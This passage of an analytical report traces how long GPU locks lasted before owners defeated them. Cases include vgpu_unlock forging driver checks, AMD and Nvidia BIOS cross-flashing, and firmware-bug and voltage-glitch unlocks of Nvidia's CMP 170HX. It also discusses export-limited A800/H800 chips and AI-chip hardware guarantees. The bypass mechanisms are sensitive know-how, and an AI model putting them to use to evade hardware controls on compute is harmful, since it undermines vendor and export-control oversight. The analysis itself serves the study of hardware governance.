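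Owners had been getting past this lock for at least seven and a half years when Nvidia withdrew it, so the withdrawal does not count as the lock's end under the definition used here. The withdrawal also does not show that the workarounds forced Nvidia to act. Nvidia kept restricting the function that businesses were more likely to pay for. GeForce passthrough supported only one virtual machine, and sharing a card among several still required a Tesla, Quadro or RTX enterprise model, according to Nvidia's answers in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards*.

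### Sharing one card with vgpu_unlock

At almost the same time, a developer called DualCoder bypassed the restriction on sharing with *vgpu_unlock*, a tool that enabled Nvidia's virtual GPU software on consumer cards. *vGPU_Unlock Wiki* (Shah, 2021) gives the developer's name as Jonathan Johansson. The oldest lines in the description of *vgpu_unlock* (DualCoder, 2021) date from 28 January 2021, though the tool may not have been public then. The video channel Level1Techs mentioned it around 2 April, and Notebookcheck published *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards* on 12 April.

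The tool covered the chips in the GTX 1080, on sale since May 2016, and the RTX 2080, on sale since September 2018, so the lock lasted a little under five years on the first card and about two and a half years on the second. The same tool defeated both at the same time, so the longer duration isn't evidence that the older card had a stronger lock. For a survival estimate, the two cards are closer to one observation than to two. People had wanted the function for years. In September 2013, for example, mrkrad offered to donate a Quadro 6000 to anyone who could make a converted card support sharing.

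Nvidia's software checked the card twice. First, two background services got the device ID from the driver's kernel module, and vgpu_unlock replaced it with a supported card's ID. The kernel module then made its own check, using two 128-bit values read from the GPU. It used one value to select an entry in a table inside the driver, and the other as a cryptographic key to verify the entry's authentication code and then decrypt the entry. The decrypted entry contained another device ID, and the module allowed sharing only if that ID belonged to a supported card.

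The owner could alter the entry despite the encryption, because the same key both made and checked the authentication code, and that key passed through the memory of the owner's computer. vgpu_unlock copied the key when the module read it, changed the ID in the entry and generated a valid code for the altered version. A public-key signature would have prevented this forgery, but the owner could still have altered the driver to skip the check.

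The tool needed more than a changed ID. DualCoder's description says that it works only if the consumer card uses the same physical chip as a supported Tesla card. It also needed Nvidia's virtual GPU driver and a Linux host, and did not work with Windows or VMware as the host, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack*. New drivers also required new work. *NVIDIA vGPU with the 510 driver* (2022) credits a member of the project's chat group with making that release usable on most consumer cards.

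It is less clear whether the tool ever worked on the RTX 30 cards. In 2021, Tom's Hardware listed one of their chips, the GA102, as supported, but a later description in a copy of *vgpu_unlock* lists support for that generation as a work in progress. Nvidia says in its answers on passthrough that GeForce cards do not support SR-IOV, a hardware standard that lets one card appear to the computer as several. This may have been the obstacle, because a false device ID cannot supply a hardware function that is missing or disabled.

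## Limits held in firmware, unsigned and signed

To remove a firmware lock, the owner has to get the card to accept different firmware, because altering the driver doesn't remove it. AMD's Radeon HD 6950 accepted a BIOS written for a different card, and its lock failed within two weeks. Since 2014, Nvidia's GPUs have given certain privileges only to firmware that Nvidia has signed. Much of that protection still holds, although news sites reported in 2023 that hobbyists had broken it.

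### How the HD 6950 became an HD 6970

The HD 6950 went on sale in mid-December 2010 as the cheaper of two cards with AMD's new Cayman chip. On 26 December, TechPowerUp's *AMD Radeon HD 6950 Can be Unlocked to HD 6970* (2010) reported that owners could turn it into the more expensive model by replacing its video BIOS.

AMD had two ways to disable shaders, according to the article that Major_A copied. One was to use fuses in the chip or on the substrate beneath it, which nobody knew how to reverse. The other was a setting in the video BIOS that disabled further shaders when the card started. AMD normally fixed the shader count of production cards in fuses. It mostly used the BIOS setting for engineering samples and reviewers' cards, which had to match a product's planned specifications.

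The first HD 6950s sold in shops still relied on the BIOS setting, and every manufacturer sold the same card with a different sticker. A commenter on TechPowerUp's announcement suspected that AMD had too many HD 6970s and turned some into HD 6950s at the last minute. That would explain why production cards had a lock meant for samples, but it is only a guess.

The HD 6970's BIOS did not contain the restrictive setting, so installing it enabled all 1,536 shaders. Nothing on the card checked whether the BIOS was meant for that model. The program used to install the BIOS sometimes reported an ID mismatch, but it ran on the owner's computer and the owner could override it.

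TechPowerUp converted an AMD engineering sample, a media sample from HIS and a retail card from ASUS. Since AMD often used the BIOS setting on samples, only the ASUS card showed what ordinary customers had bought. Three days later, Mason (2010), in *BIOS upgrade turns AMD Radeon HD 6950 into HD 6970*, put the total at 79 cards without a failure. Owners whose cards failed may have been less likely to report it, but a very high success rate is plausible for cards that were identical apart from the sticker. Trying the conversion also carried little risk, because each card had a second BIOS that the owner could switch to if the first stopped working.

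Some converted cards were unstable. In the forum thread *How to enable additional shaders on Radeon HD 6950*, a user called Qed wrote that several owners saw errors in the picture, even with the memory running at the HD 6950's normal speed. The errors stopped when these owners kept the card's own BIOS and changed only the shader setting. The HD 6970's BIOS also raised the memory voltage, and Qed suspected that it shortened the delays between memory operations. These memory settings were therefore a more likely cause than the extra shaders, which suggests that AMD had disabled working circuits.

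Mason also had a doubt about power, because the HD 6950 had two six-pin power connectors, whereas the HD 6970 had one six-pin and one eight-pin. Forum members thought this would not matter with a good power supply. Another owner saw the GPU's voltage jump every 20 seconds, but the jumps continued after the owner restored the original BIOS, so the conversion may not have caused them.

### What Nvidia began to sign in 2014

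Nvidia engineer Andy Ritger announced on 26 September 2014 that certain parts of Maxwell chips would be available only to firmware that Nvidia had signed. His notice, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, went to the developers of Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia cards that volunteers had built largely by reverse engineering. Falcon is Nvidia's name for the small control processors on its GPUs. Ritger described the set of restricted functions as small but expected it to grow with each generation. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images* reported that the signing requirement initially covered some thermal functions and would also hurt makers of knock-off graphics cards.

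Nvidia had used Falcon processors since its G98 chip, according to hexkyz and SciresM, but some GPU registers now responded only to signed programs. The host computer cannot read or write the processor's memory while the chip's boot program checks the signature or while the signed program runs, so an owner cannot swap the code after it passes the check.

Courbot (2016), in *[PREVIEW] GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*, described the signed loader that verifies the other firmware on the GTX 900 series. The loader sets aside a write-protected area of the card's memory and checks the other firmware there, where the host cannot tamper with it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Ampere cards have a similar protected area that holds data for power management, and only the most privileged code can access it once it is set up.

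### Nouveau's cards stuck at low speed

Nouveau's developers could write their own firmware for these processors, as they had for earlier cards, but they could not sign it. They had to wait almost 17 months for Nvidia to release signed files. Phoronix's *That Was Fast* reported that the lead developer had 3D games running by the end of the day the files appeared, so the missing signature had clearly been the main obstacle.

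Even after the release, Nouveau had no usable firmware for the power management unit, the control processor that handles fans and clock speeds. Courbot explained that the loader accepted only the graphics firmware. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* noted that both GTX 900 and GTX 10 series cards stayed at their startup speeds, which are usually very low.

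In September 2016, Herbst listed fan control as working up to the first Maxwell chips but missing on second-generation Maxwell, because it needed signed firmware. Herbst also wrote patches to change the GTX 900's clocks, using what Phoronix's *Experimental Nouveau Reclocking Patches Updated, Including For Maxwell GPUs* called a "hacky workaround". Signing may therefore not have completely blocked clock changes, but raising the clocks is risky when the driver can't control the fan. A year later, Herbst and Peres still listed fan management and clock changes as missing on the GTX 10 series.

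Nvidia's own driver ran the same cards at full speed, so the limit blocked something the chips could do. It may have been a side effect rather than a goal. Courbot's explanation was that Nvidia changes its driver and firmware together, while Linux has to keep old versions working indefinitely. Whatever the motive, skilled developers who badly wanted the function went without it for years.

### Which check the 2023 tools defeated

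In August 2023, two hobbyists released altered versions of NVFlash, Nvidia's program for writing a card's video BIOS. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) reported that owners could now modify the BIOS on cards up to the RTX 20 series. On newer cards, up to the RTX 4090, they could install an unmodified BIOS from a different board (cross-flashing). HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* repeated the news. If the reports were right, the signature lock introduced with the GTX 900 series had lasted nine years.

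A new BIOS has to pass two sets of checks. NVFlash, which runs on the owner's computer, compares the file with the card and then sends it to a Falcon processor on the GPU, which can still reject it. Both hobbyists wrote that they had removed only the checks in NVFlash.

*nvflashk* (2023) forces NVFlash to ignore mismatched board IDs. Its developer created it after getting a mismatch error while trying to install a BIOS with a 1,000-watt power limit on an RTX 4090. The developer warned that a card might not start with the new BIOS, and did not believe that the tool allowed modified BIOSes. Deleted member 218758 (2023), then using the name Veii, presented the other tool in *(omg)vflash*. Veii explained that it bypassed the checks made before the command reached Falcon, which then accepted or refused the file.

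Users tested the tools within days, in the same *(omg)vflash* thread. One changed two letters in the start-up message of a GTX 1070 Ti's BIOS, and the card's own firmware rejected the file because its signature was no longer valid. Another put a newer display module into an RTX 3080's BIOS, and the flashing program rejected the file as invalid. The second test is weaker evidence about the chip, since the file may never have reached it.

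A GTX 1050 Ti accepted a modified BIOS, but the user had changed only two bytes in a part that the signature did not cover, and had written it with the ordinary NVFlash. Veii added that on the GTX 10 series some changes to signed parts could reach the flash memory, but Nvidia's driver would then not run the card. TechPowerUp later reported that signature checks by the GPU's security processor made BIOS modification impossible for most users, which is hard to reconcile with the site's original headline.

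GTX 900 series chips required signatures on certain Falcon programs, but apparently only the flashing program checked the certificate for the BIOS settings, such as power limits. Owners were exchanging modified firmware for the GTX 970 and 980 by October 2014, about a month after the cards went on sale. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA NVFlash with Certificate Checks Bypassed* later offered altered versions of the flashing program that skipped this check. An altered flashing program was no longer enough for the GTX 10 series. In *Any closer to custom Pascal bios?*, a forum user wrote that people could make a custom BIOS but nobody could produce a certificate for it.

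| Cards | BIOS with altered settings | Unaltered BIOS from another board |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 900 | Worked from about October 2014 | Works |
| GTX 10 | Fails if the change affects a signed part | Works |
| RTX 20 | TechPowerUp reported success, but Veii could not confirm it | Works |
| RTX 30 and RTX 40 | No known success | Works between boards with the same GPU model |

The nine-year figure is therefore wrong for every generation. The lock on the GTX 900's BIOS settings lasted about a month. The chip's check on the GTX 10 series, on sale since May 2016, is a censored case because owners still knew of no way around it in 2025, more than eight and a half years later. Interest in such old cards had probably faded by then, though.

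### What cross-flashing achieved

Cross-flashing could still raise a card's limits. One owner of an RTX 3080 with a 350-watt limit installed the BIOS of an ASUS card that allowed 450 watts. Some newer RTX 4090s ran at no more than 1.07 volts, and a BIOS from an earlier version of the card restored the 1.1-volt maximum. The chips accepted these files because Nvidia had signed them, and a signature does not by itself tie a BIOS to one board. An owner who cannot write a BIOS with higher limits may therefore be able to install one signed for another card.

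This was possible before 2023. According to TechPowerUp, a modder called Vipeax had already released a version of NVFlash that let owners put other manufacturers' BIOSes on RTX 20 Founders Edition cards, the ones Nvidia sells itself. Veii's tool also had a private release in June 2022, 14 months before the public one. Veii had started with no knowledge of assembly language, the low-level code involved. Modders needed patience to remove a check from a program on their own computers, but they didn't need access to Nvidia's keys.

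The tools did not lead to another conversion like the HD 6950's. A reader asked whether an RTX 3090 BIOS could restore the disabled cores on an RTX 3080 Ti, but Veii wrote that on the RTX 30 and 40 series Falcon blocks any BIOS that would turn the card into a different product. AMD had also closed this route. W1zzard, the editor of TechPowerUp, wrote under the 2023 article that AMD now disables cores with fuses because BIOS locks had proved too easy to get around. AMD signs its BIOSes too, though on the RX 5000 series the signature covered only parts of the BIOS.

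A signed BIOS also does not lock a function that the owner can enable through another component. Resizable BAR lets the computer's processor address all of a card's memory at once, instead of through a small window. AMD added it to its older RX 5000 cards with an update, but Nvidia did not add it to the RTX 20 series. The modification NVStrapsReBAR enabled it on those cards without changing their signed BIOS, as the later TechPowerUp report explained. The modification instead changed the motherboard's firmware, which negotiates the size of the window with the card at start-up. Its developer could not get it to work on the GTX 10 series.

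### Driver functions that moved onto the GPU

Since the RTX 20 series, Nvidia has been moving work from the driver into signed firmware. GPUs from that series onward contain a GPU System Processor (GSP), which can take over start-up and management tasks from the driver on the host. With driver 470.94, only a few products used the GSP by default, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware*. By driver 575.64, every GPU that supported it used it by default, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. Nvidia says it made the change for speed, because the GSP can reach the hardware with less delay.

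The driver's main component, the resource manager, is now split between the host and the GSP, as Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes. Threedots.ovh lists the core of Nvidia's older kernel module at 44 MB and the equivalent file in the open modules at 6.3 MB. The difference overstates how much code moved to the GSP, because the older module also contains firmware for other processors and supports GPUs that have no GSP.

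An owner can edit the host's part but not the GSP's, because the GPU will not start altered GSP firmware. Owners also can't always move the work back to the host. In *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, a user called Tianxiang tried to turn off the GSP firmware and learned that this was possible only with Nvidia's proprietary modules, because the open ones depend on it. Blackwell cards on Linux need the open modules, so their owners can't turn the firmware off. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that on data-centre GPUs with confidential computing, the first firmware must also pass checks by a separate security chip and by the GPU's own boot ROM.

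The vgpu_unlock tool enabled virtual GPU sharing because the check ran in the host's memory, where the owner could forge the result. According to the Linux kernel documentation, virtual GPU mode on Hopper and Blackwell is one of the settings behind the dedicated security processor, and the new open-source Linux driver reads it before loading other firmware. An owner could alter the driver to misreport the setting, but the setting on the card would not change.

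This protection covers only decisions that are moved to the GSP. The RTX 4090 and 5090 both have a GSP, but the decision whether to allow direct memory access between cards stayed on the host, so editing the open modules was enough to restore that access. A GSP program that relies on information from the host would have a similar weakness, since the owner could supply false information without changing the program.

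The move also let Nouveau manage newer cards by loading Nvidia's signed GSP firmware and sending it requests. Its developers no longer have to write their own management firmware, which the chip would reject. But they depend on Nvidia for the signed firmware and cannot change what it allows. GTX 900 and GTX 10 cards have no GSP, so this does not solve their clock-speed problem.

Some proposals for AI chips rely on the same protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adding controls through signed firmware with rollback protection, but warns that physical attacks can defeat the signature check. In 2026, a researcher used a bug in signed firmware to remove limits from an Ampere mining card without the signing keys, according to KOCPC's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026).

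## Limits set by fuses in the chip

A fuse is permanent, but the strength of a fuse lock also depends on the component that reads the fuse and enforces the limit. The best-documented example is the mining card that hobbyists unlocked in 2026, where different parts of the lock failed in different ways.

### Cut connections, wired fuses and fuses that firmware reads

The most thorough way to disable a circuit is to cut its connections. No signal can then reach it, so software can't turn it back on. gordan suspected that Nvidia did this to the GTS 450.

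A vendor can also wire a fuse directly to the circuit it controls, so that the fuse's value determines, for example, whether a group of arithmetic units receives a clock signal. Programs may be able to read the value, but they don't control the circuit, so an owner who took over a program would still have to attack the hardware to remove the limit.

The weakest arrangement relies on firmware to apply the fuse's setting. At start-up, the firmware reads the fuse and writes a matching value into a register that controls the chip's circuits. Because the firmware must be able to write to the register, other code with the same privileges can change the value, and the blown fuse then has no effect. Chip makers have a good reason to build registers that override fuses, since engineers can use them to test a configuration before making it permanent.

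An ordinary owner can't tell these arrangements apart until someone gains control of the privileged firmware. If the function then comes back, a register was controlling it. If it doesn't, the limit may be wired in, or nobody has found the right register yet.

### What Nvidia disabled on the CMP 170HX

Nvidia launched the CMP 170HX, a card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, on 1 September 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. It uses the GA100 chip, the same design as in the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU at the time. Ethereum mining depends on fast memory and integer arithmetic, so Nvidia could restrict almost everything else without making the card worse for miners. The restrictions removed most of the card's value for people running AI models, so the card fits McAfee's condition for a profitable damaged good very well.

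The GA100 has 128 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units. Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* reports that 108 of them are active in the A100 and 70 in the mining card. Nvidia also slowed one type of instruction on the mining card's remaining units. This instruction, the fused multiply-add (FMA), calculates a × b + c in a single step, and most AI and scientific software relies on it. In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, the hardware enthusiast niconiconi measured the card's speed on 32-bit numbers (FP32) at 0.39 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS) with FMA, and about 6.25 TFLOPS with separate multiplications and additions.

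The restriction on FP32 was narrower than these figures suggest, because it slowed FMA instructions but barely affected separate additions and multiplications. Each multiprocessor has 64 FP32 units, so 70 multiprocessors at 1.41 GHz can complete 70 × 64 × 1.41 billion instructions per second, or about 6.3 trillion. An FMA counts as two operations, so full speed is 12.6 TFLOPS, and the measured 0.39 TFLOPS is one thirty-second of that. A separate addition or multiplication counts as one operation, so the measured 6.25 TFLOPS was already close to full speed. niconiconi's expected peak of 25 TFLOPS was based on twice as many FP32 units per multiprocessor as the chip has.

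Integer arithmetic ran at about 62% of the A100's speed, close to the 65% expected from the number of multiprocessors. Double-precision arithmetic reached only 0.18 TFLOPS with FMA and half that without FMA.

Nvidia sold the card with 8 GB or 10 GB of memory. But according to *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026), the package contained about 80 GB in the 8 GB version and about 40 GB in the 10 GB version.

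The card also had a very slow connection to the rest of the computer over PCIe, the standard link for graphics cards. It ran at PCIe's first-generation speed over four lanes and carried 0.85 GB per second in niconiconi's test. Something in the chip or its firmware held the link at that speed, and the board lacked the capacitors for the other 12 of its 16 lanes. An owner could solder on the capacitors, but 16 lanes at first-generation speed would still carry only about 4 GB per second. The board also lacked the parts for NVLink, Nvidia's much faster link between GPUs.

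### Programs that avoided the slow instruction

The first way around the FMA limit was to run software that didn't use the instruction, which required no change to the card. In October 2023, about two years after the card's launch, niconiconi was testing such software. One program, a fluid simulation called FluidX3D, went from 2,276 to 7,684 million cell updates per second, reaching 90% of an A100's speed. Nvidia's limit was still in place, but it applied to one type of instruction, and programmers can use others. Hackaday's *Hacking an NVIDIA CMP 170HX Crypto GPU for EM Sim Work* (September 2024) reported on the project.

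How much a program gained from avoiding FMA depended on how much arithmetic it did for each byte it read from memory. The card's memory delivered about 1,355 GB per second. With FMA, the card could do only 0.39 TFLOPS, which slowed any program that did more than about 0.29 operations per byte. Without FMA, this threshold rose to 4.6. FluidX3D does about 1.7 operations per byte, so the throttle had slowed it. niconiconi's own electromagnetic field simulation does only 0.25, and it ran at close to the memory's full speed even with FMA.

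*Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) applied the same idea to AI software. FP32 speed rose more than 15-fold, which matches the gap between 0.39 and 6.25 TFLOPS. Language models ran more than three times as fast at some numerical precisions. The method could not raise FP32 speed much further, because a program that avoids FMA needs two instructions instead of one and so reaches at most half of the chip's full 12.6 TFLOPS.

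This was a partial break, so it doesn't end the lock's lifetime under the definition used here. Someone had to alter each program, which is often impractical because many scientific libraries contain hand-written code that uses FMA. Multiplying and adding in separate steps also rounds the result twice instead of once, which can make some calculations less accurate. The limits on memory and PCIe remained. Because Nvidia signed the firmware, niconiconi didn't expect modified versions to help for the foreseeable future.

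### The secure coprocessor flaw

According to KOCPC, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine* in June 2026, four years and nine months after the card's launch. The paper described a memory-handling bug in a program signed by Nvidia that let the host computer gain the privileges of the GPU's secure coprocessor without a forged signature. With those privileges, the host could change the registers that control several of the card's limits.

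A user on Nvidia's developer forum shared a July 2026 benchmark of eight unlocked cards in the thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. FP32 speed rose from 0.39 to 12.6 TFLOPS, the full speed of 70 multiprocessors, so the unlock removed the throttle but almost certainly didn't restore any disabled multiprocessors. Each card had 64 GB of memory after the unlock, and all eight passed a byte-by-byte memory check. KOCPC gives the new speed as 94 TFLOPS, which must be a mistake, because the 31-fold increase reported in the same article would give about 12.

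Some limits remained after the unlock. Calculations with 8-bit integers (INT8), which some compressed AI models use, were 3.7 times slower than 16-bit floating-point calculations on the same cards, whereas on an A100 they are twice as fast. The PCIe link in this test still carried only about 1 GB per second. KOCPC reports that the unlock could raise the link to second-generation speed but not third-generation speed, and could enable all 16 lanes if the owner soldered on the missing capacitors. Pry had found no way past the remaining limits but did not call them unbreakable.

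The cards were still useful for AI. Together, the eight ran GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters, at 30 tokens (word fragments) per second. A single card ran a 72-billion-parameter model at 27 tokens per second. To get around the INT8 limit, the tester recommended models that store their parameters in 4 bits but calculate with 16-bit numbers.

Ordinary owners could get the extra memory through cmpunlocker, a patch for Nvidia's Linux driver. It raised the 8 GB card to 64 GB and the 10 GB card to 40 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*. An experimental version made the 10 GB card report 80 GB, but programs hung or failed when they used more than about 40 GB, according to Popular AI's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (2026). KOCPC had described the full 80 GB as real because a test wrote different values to all the addresses and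 read them back. The failures fit Kate's figure of about 40 GB better. The developer of cmpunlocker stopped work in late November, but other volunteers have continued with their own versions.

It is unclear how far the flaw extends to newer chips. KOCPC warned that confidential computing on Nvidia's later data-centre GPUs also depends on privileged signed firmware. But Hopper and Blackwell chips may not have the same bug. On those chips, the separate security processor handles secure boot instead of the older one, according to *gpu* (2026), a proposed change to the open-source Linux driver.

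### Whether fuses or firmware held the limits

Accounts of the card disagree about where Nvidia put the limits. KOCPC attributes them to fuses and reports that Nvidia called them irreversible. Tom's Hardware attributes them to firmware, and so does *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a conference talk about unlocking the card. Krohn's group installed several versions of the mining card's BIOS on an engineering sample of the A100 and concluded that the BIOS, rather than fuses or defects, limited computing speed and memory.

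The experiment is good evidence that the BIOS could impose these limits without a mining card's fuses. It doesn't rule out other limits in the mining cards' fuses, and Kate's later work showed that there were some. For FMA speed and most of the memory, it made little difference to owners whether the BIOS or the fuses set the limit, because either way it depended on a register that privileged code could change.

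On the 8 GB card, firmware probably hid most of the capacity of four memory stacks, while fuses disabled a fifth. According to Ernicke, the card contains five 16 GB stacks of memory chips, or 80 GB in total. Its memory bus is 4,096 bits wide and each stack uses 1,024 bits, so only four stacks can have been active. Those four hold 64 GB, the amount that the software unlock recovered.

### Changing the fuses themselves

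On 10 November 2026, Kate published a hardware attack that recovered the fifth memory stack. Of the ten 8 GB cards she examined, nine had 80 GB of working memory and the tenth had 64 GB. The unlocked cards had 120 to 126 working multiprocessors, more than Nvidia enables on the A100. In one test of 16-bit arithmetic, a modified card reached 85.9 TFLOPS, compared with 72.5 for an A100 and 50.1 for a mining card with only the software unlock.

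Blown fuses can't be restored, so Kate blew additional ones instead. She argued that in a secure design, blowing a fuse should only add restrictions, so that an owner who learned to do it would gain nothing. On the GA100, blowing some additional fuses removes restrictions. The chip's fuse controller normally blocks such changes, but it relies on settings it reads at start-up, and a brief disturbance in the power supply can make it misread them. The owner could cause that disturbance because they had physical access to the board.

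| Limit | As sold | Software unlock, mid-2026 | Changed fuses, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed with FMA | 0.39 TFLOPS | 12.6 TFLOPS | 22.8 TFLOPS |
| Active multiprocessors | 70 | Almost certainly 70 | 120–126 |
| Memory on the 8 GB card | 8 GB | 64 GB | 64–80 GB |
| PCIe | First generation, 4 lanes | Second generation, 16 lanes with soldering | Fourth generation reported, third generation with 16 lanes in the published test |
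| NVLink | None | None | Working link shown between two cards |

The software unlock did not restore the disabled multiprocessors, the fifth memory stack or NVLink. This is the expected result if fuses controlled this hardware directly. These limits lasted about 62 months, only five months longer than the ones that software could change.

The attack is much harder than installing a patched driver. According to Ernicke, it requires soldering and one to 48 hours of repeated attempts, and a mistake can ruin the card. Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, put the cost of the parts at only $8. Despite the difficulty, other owners soon repeated the attack. Popular AI describes a hobbyist who worked for nearly 15 hours with help from AI coding tools and reported 80 GB and 126 multiprocessors on 15 November, five days after Kate's article. Later that month, some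 owners reported success and others failed while programming the fuses.

Kate had told Nvidia about the weakness before publishing, and another researcher had found it independently. Nvidia could fix a bug like Pry's with new firmware, but it probably can't fix the fuse controller in chips it has already sold, because the controller is a circuit.

Some of the disabled parts may have been faulty. Tom's Hardware says the mining cards were made from chips that did not meet the A100's requirements, and Ernicke cautions that Kate's results don't show whether parts were disabled because of defects or to segment the market. Nine successes on ten cards suggest that Nvidia disabled a lot of working memory. But the sample is small, and Nvidia may have rejected memory that was good enough for a hobbyist.

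### Why the lock lasted almost five years

Few people had much reason to attack the lock at first. The card cost about $4,500 new (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*), and its buyers were miners who didn't need the missing functions. After Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, used cards sold for $400–500 in China, and niconiconi considered them useful only for a narrow range of programs.

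Prices rose sharply once the unlock became public. Users on Nvidia's forum remembered paying $150–200 beforehand and seeing $600 on the day of the announcement. Some sellers then cancelled orders or demanded twice the agreed price. The user who shared the July benchmark paid about $1,100 each for ten cards. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* describes a similar rise, from $100–200 to listings of $1,200–2,000. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* gave the price of an A100 as $20,000.

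These prices roughly show what the locked functions were worth, although a general memory shortage also made the cards more attractive in 2026. The low price before the unlock suggests that few people expected the lock to fail, and probably that few were trying to break it. The time the lock lasted therefore overstates how well it resisted attack. Kate's hardware attack came only five months after Pry's paper, when many more people knew what the card contained and had a reason to want it.

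### Compute units on the ASRock BC-250

ASRock's BC-250, another board from the mining boom, uses an AMD chip closely related to the PlayStation 5's, with 24 compute units active instead of the console's 36. In 2026, a driver-level patch turned on disabled units.

Since a driver change was enough to turn those units on, the host computer must have been able to change the setting that kept them off, whatever the chip's fuses recorded. This lock was weaker than the one on the CMP 170HX, where the host first had to gain the secure coprocessor's privileges. So moving from BIOS locks to fuses, as W1zzard described AMD doing, doesn't by itself make a lock strong.

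The BC-250's lock still survived for several years, probably because few people used the board outside mining.

### Slower links on the A800 and H800

Some fused limits, such as those on AMD's Cayman chips, have apparently never been publicly reversed, but interest in the Cayman cards disappeared long ago.

Nvidia's A800 and H800 are more relevant to AI policy. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, based partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 whose NVLink connection carried 400 GB per second instead of 600. The H800 followed in 2023, also with 400 GB per second, compared with 900 on the H100.

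Nvidia said when it introduced the A800 that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit, but it did not explain what enforced this. Fuses most likely do. The A100 has 12 NVLink connections of 50 GB per second each, so Nvidia could have reached the A800's 400 GB per second by permanently disabling four of them. No method of restoring the full speed of the A800 or H800 is publicly known. Both are therefore censored cases, with limits that have lasted about four years so far on the A800 and more than three and a half on the H800.

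The age of these locks is weak evidence that they are strong. The main buyers of the chips were companies, which had warranties and supplier relationships to protect and would have had little reason to publish a successful break. Hobbyists, who published most of the other breaks, rarely owned these chips.

Buyers could also reduce the effect of a slow link by dividing the work differently. The July benchmark of the mining cards is an extreme example because their PCIe links carried about 1 GB per second. The tester split a 72-billion-parameter model across two cards in two ways. The cards processed a prompt of about 4,000 tokens at 420 tokens per second when they shared the work within each layer, which requires constant communication, and at 1,084 tokens per second when each card handled a different group of layers. The faster rate was about the same as a single card's. The test ran a model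 that was already trained, and training one across many chips usually requires more communication.

The A800's limit has looked less secure since November 2026, because the card uses the GA100 chip, in which Kate found the fuse weakness. The system report from her two modified mining cards shows all 12 NVLink connections between them. If fuses also set the A800's limit, the same weakness might let someone remove that limit, though nobody has publicly shown this. The H800 uses a newer chip, and neither of the flaws found in 2026 is known to affect it.

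## Lite Hash Rate: a limit spread over driver, firmware and chip

Nvidia enforced its 2021 limit on Ethereum mining, which it later labelled Lite Hash Rate (LHR), through the driver, the card's firmware and the chip together. Unlike the A800's slower NVLink, which is slow for every program, LHR slowed a card only when it appeared to be mining Ethereum. Games and most other software ran at full speed. An owner could therefore get around the limit either by defeating the protection and switching the limit off, or by mining in a way that the limit did not detect.

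### How a card recognised mining

In mining, computers compete to find a number whose hash meets a target, and the winner earns new coins. The hash rate is the number of attempts per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). Ethereum used an algorithm called Ethash, in which each attempt mixes in parts of a dataset too large for the chip's cache (*Ethereum ECCPoW*, 2021). The card has to fetch those parts from its main memory, so memory bandwidth, more than arithmetic speed, determines its hash rate.

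An Ethereum miner therefore keeps a card's memory busy with scattered reads for hours. This pattern is fairly distinctive, but Nvidia did not publish what its detector looked for. Writing for Nvidia in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) said only that the driver detected "specific attributes" of the algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. On Reverse Engineering Stack Exchange, one person guessed that it looked for loops of Ethereum's hash function, while another thought it limited scattered memory reads. According to IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limit applied only to Ethash and similar algorithms, largely because Ether was the most profitable coin to mine on a GPU.

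The mining pool 2Miners observed the detector's effect on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate started at about 116 MH/s and dropped to about 64 MH/s after two minutes, a fall of 45%. The delay suggests that the detector relied on a program's behaviour over time, not its name or code.

### What the "secure handshake" protected

Nvidia announced the limit on 18 February 2021, along with a line of dedicated mining cards, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale. It first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limit. It then said, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reported, that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS prevented removal.

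Nvidia did not explain the handshake further, but Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, described it as signature checks on the BIOS and the driver. If so, the card would reject an altered driver, and owners could not remove the limit by editing the driver, as they had with the cap on video encoding. The driver could detect mining while the firmware and the chip verified that the driver came from Nvidia. This addresses the main weakness of a driver lock, but the limit then depends on Nvidia never signing a driver without it.

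### The driver Nvidia released by mistake

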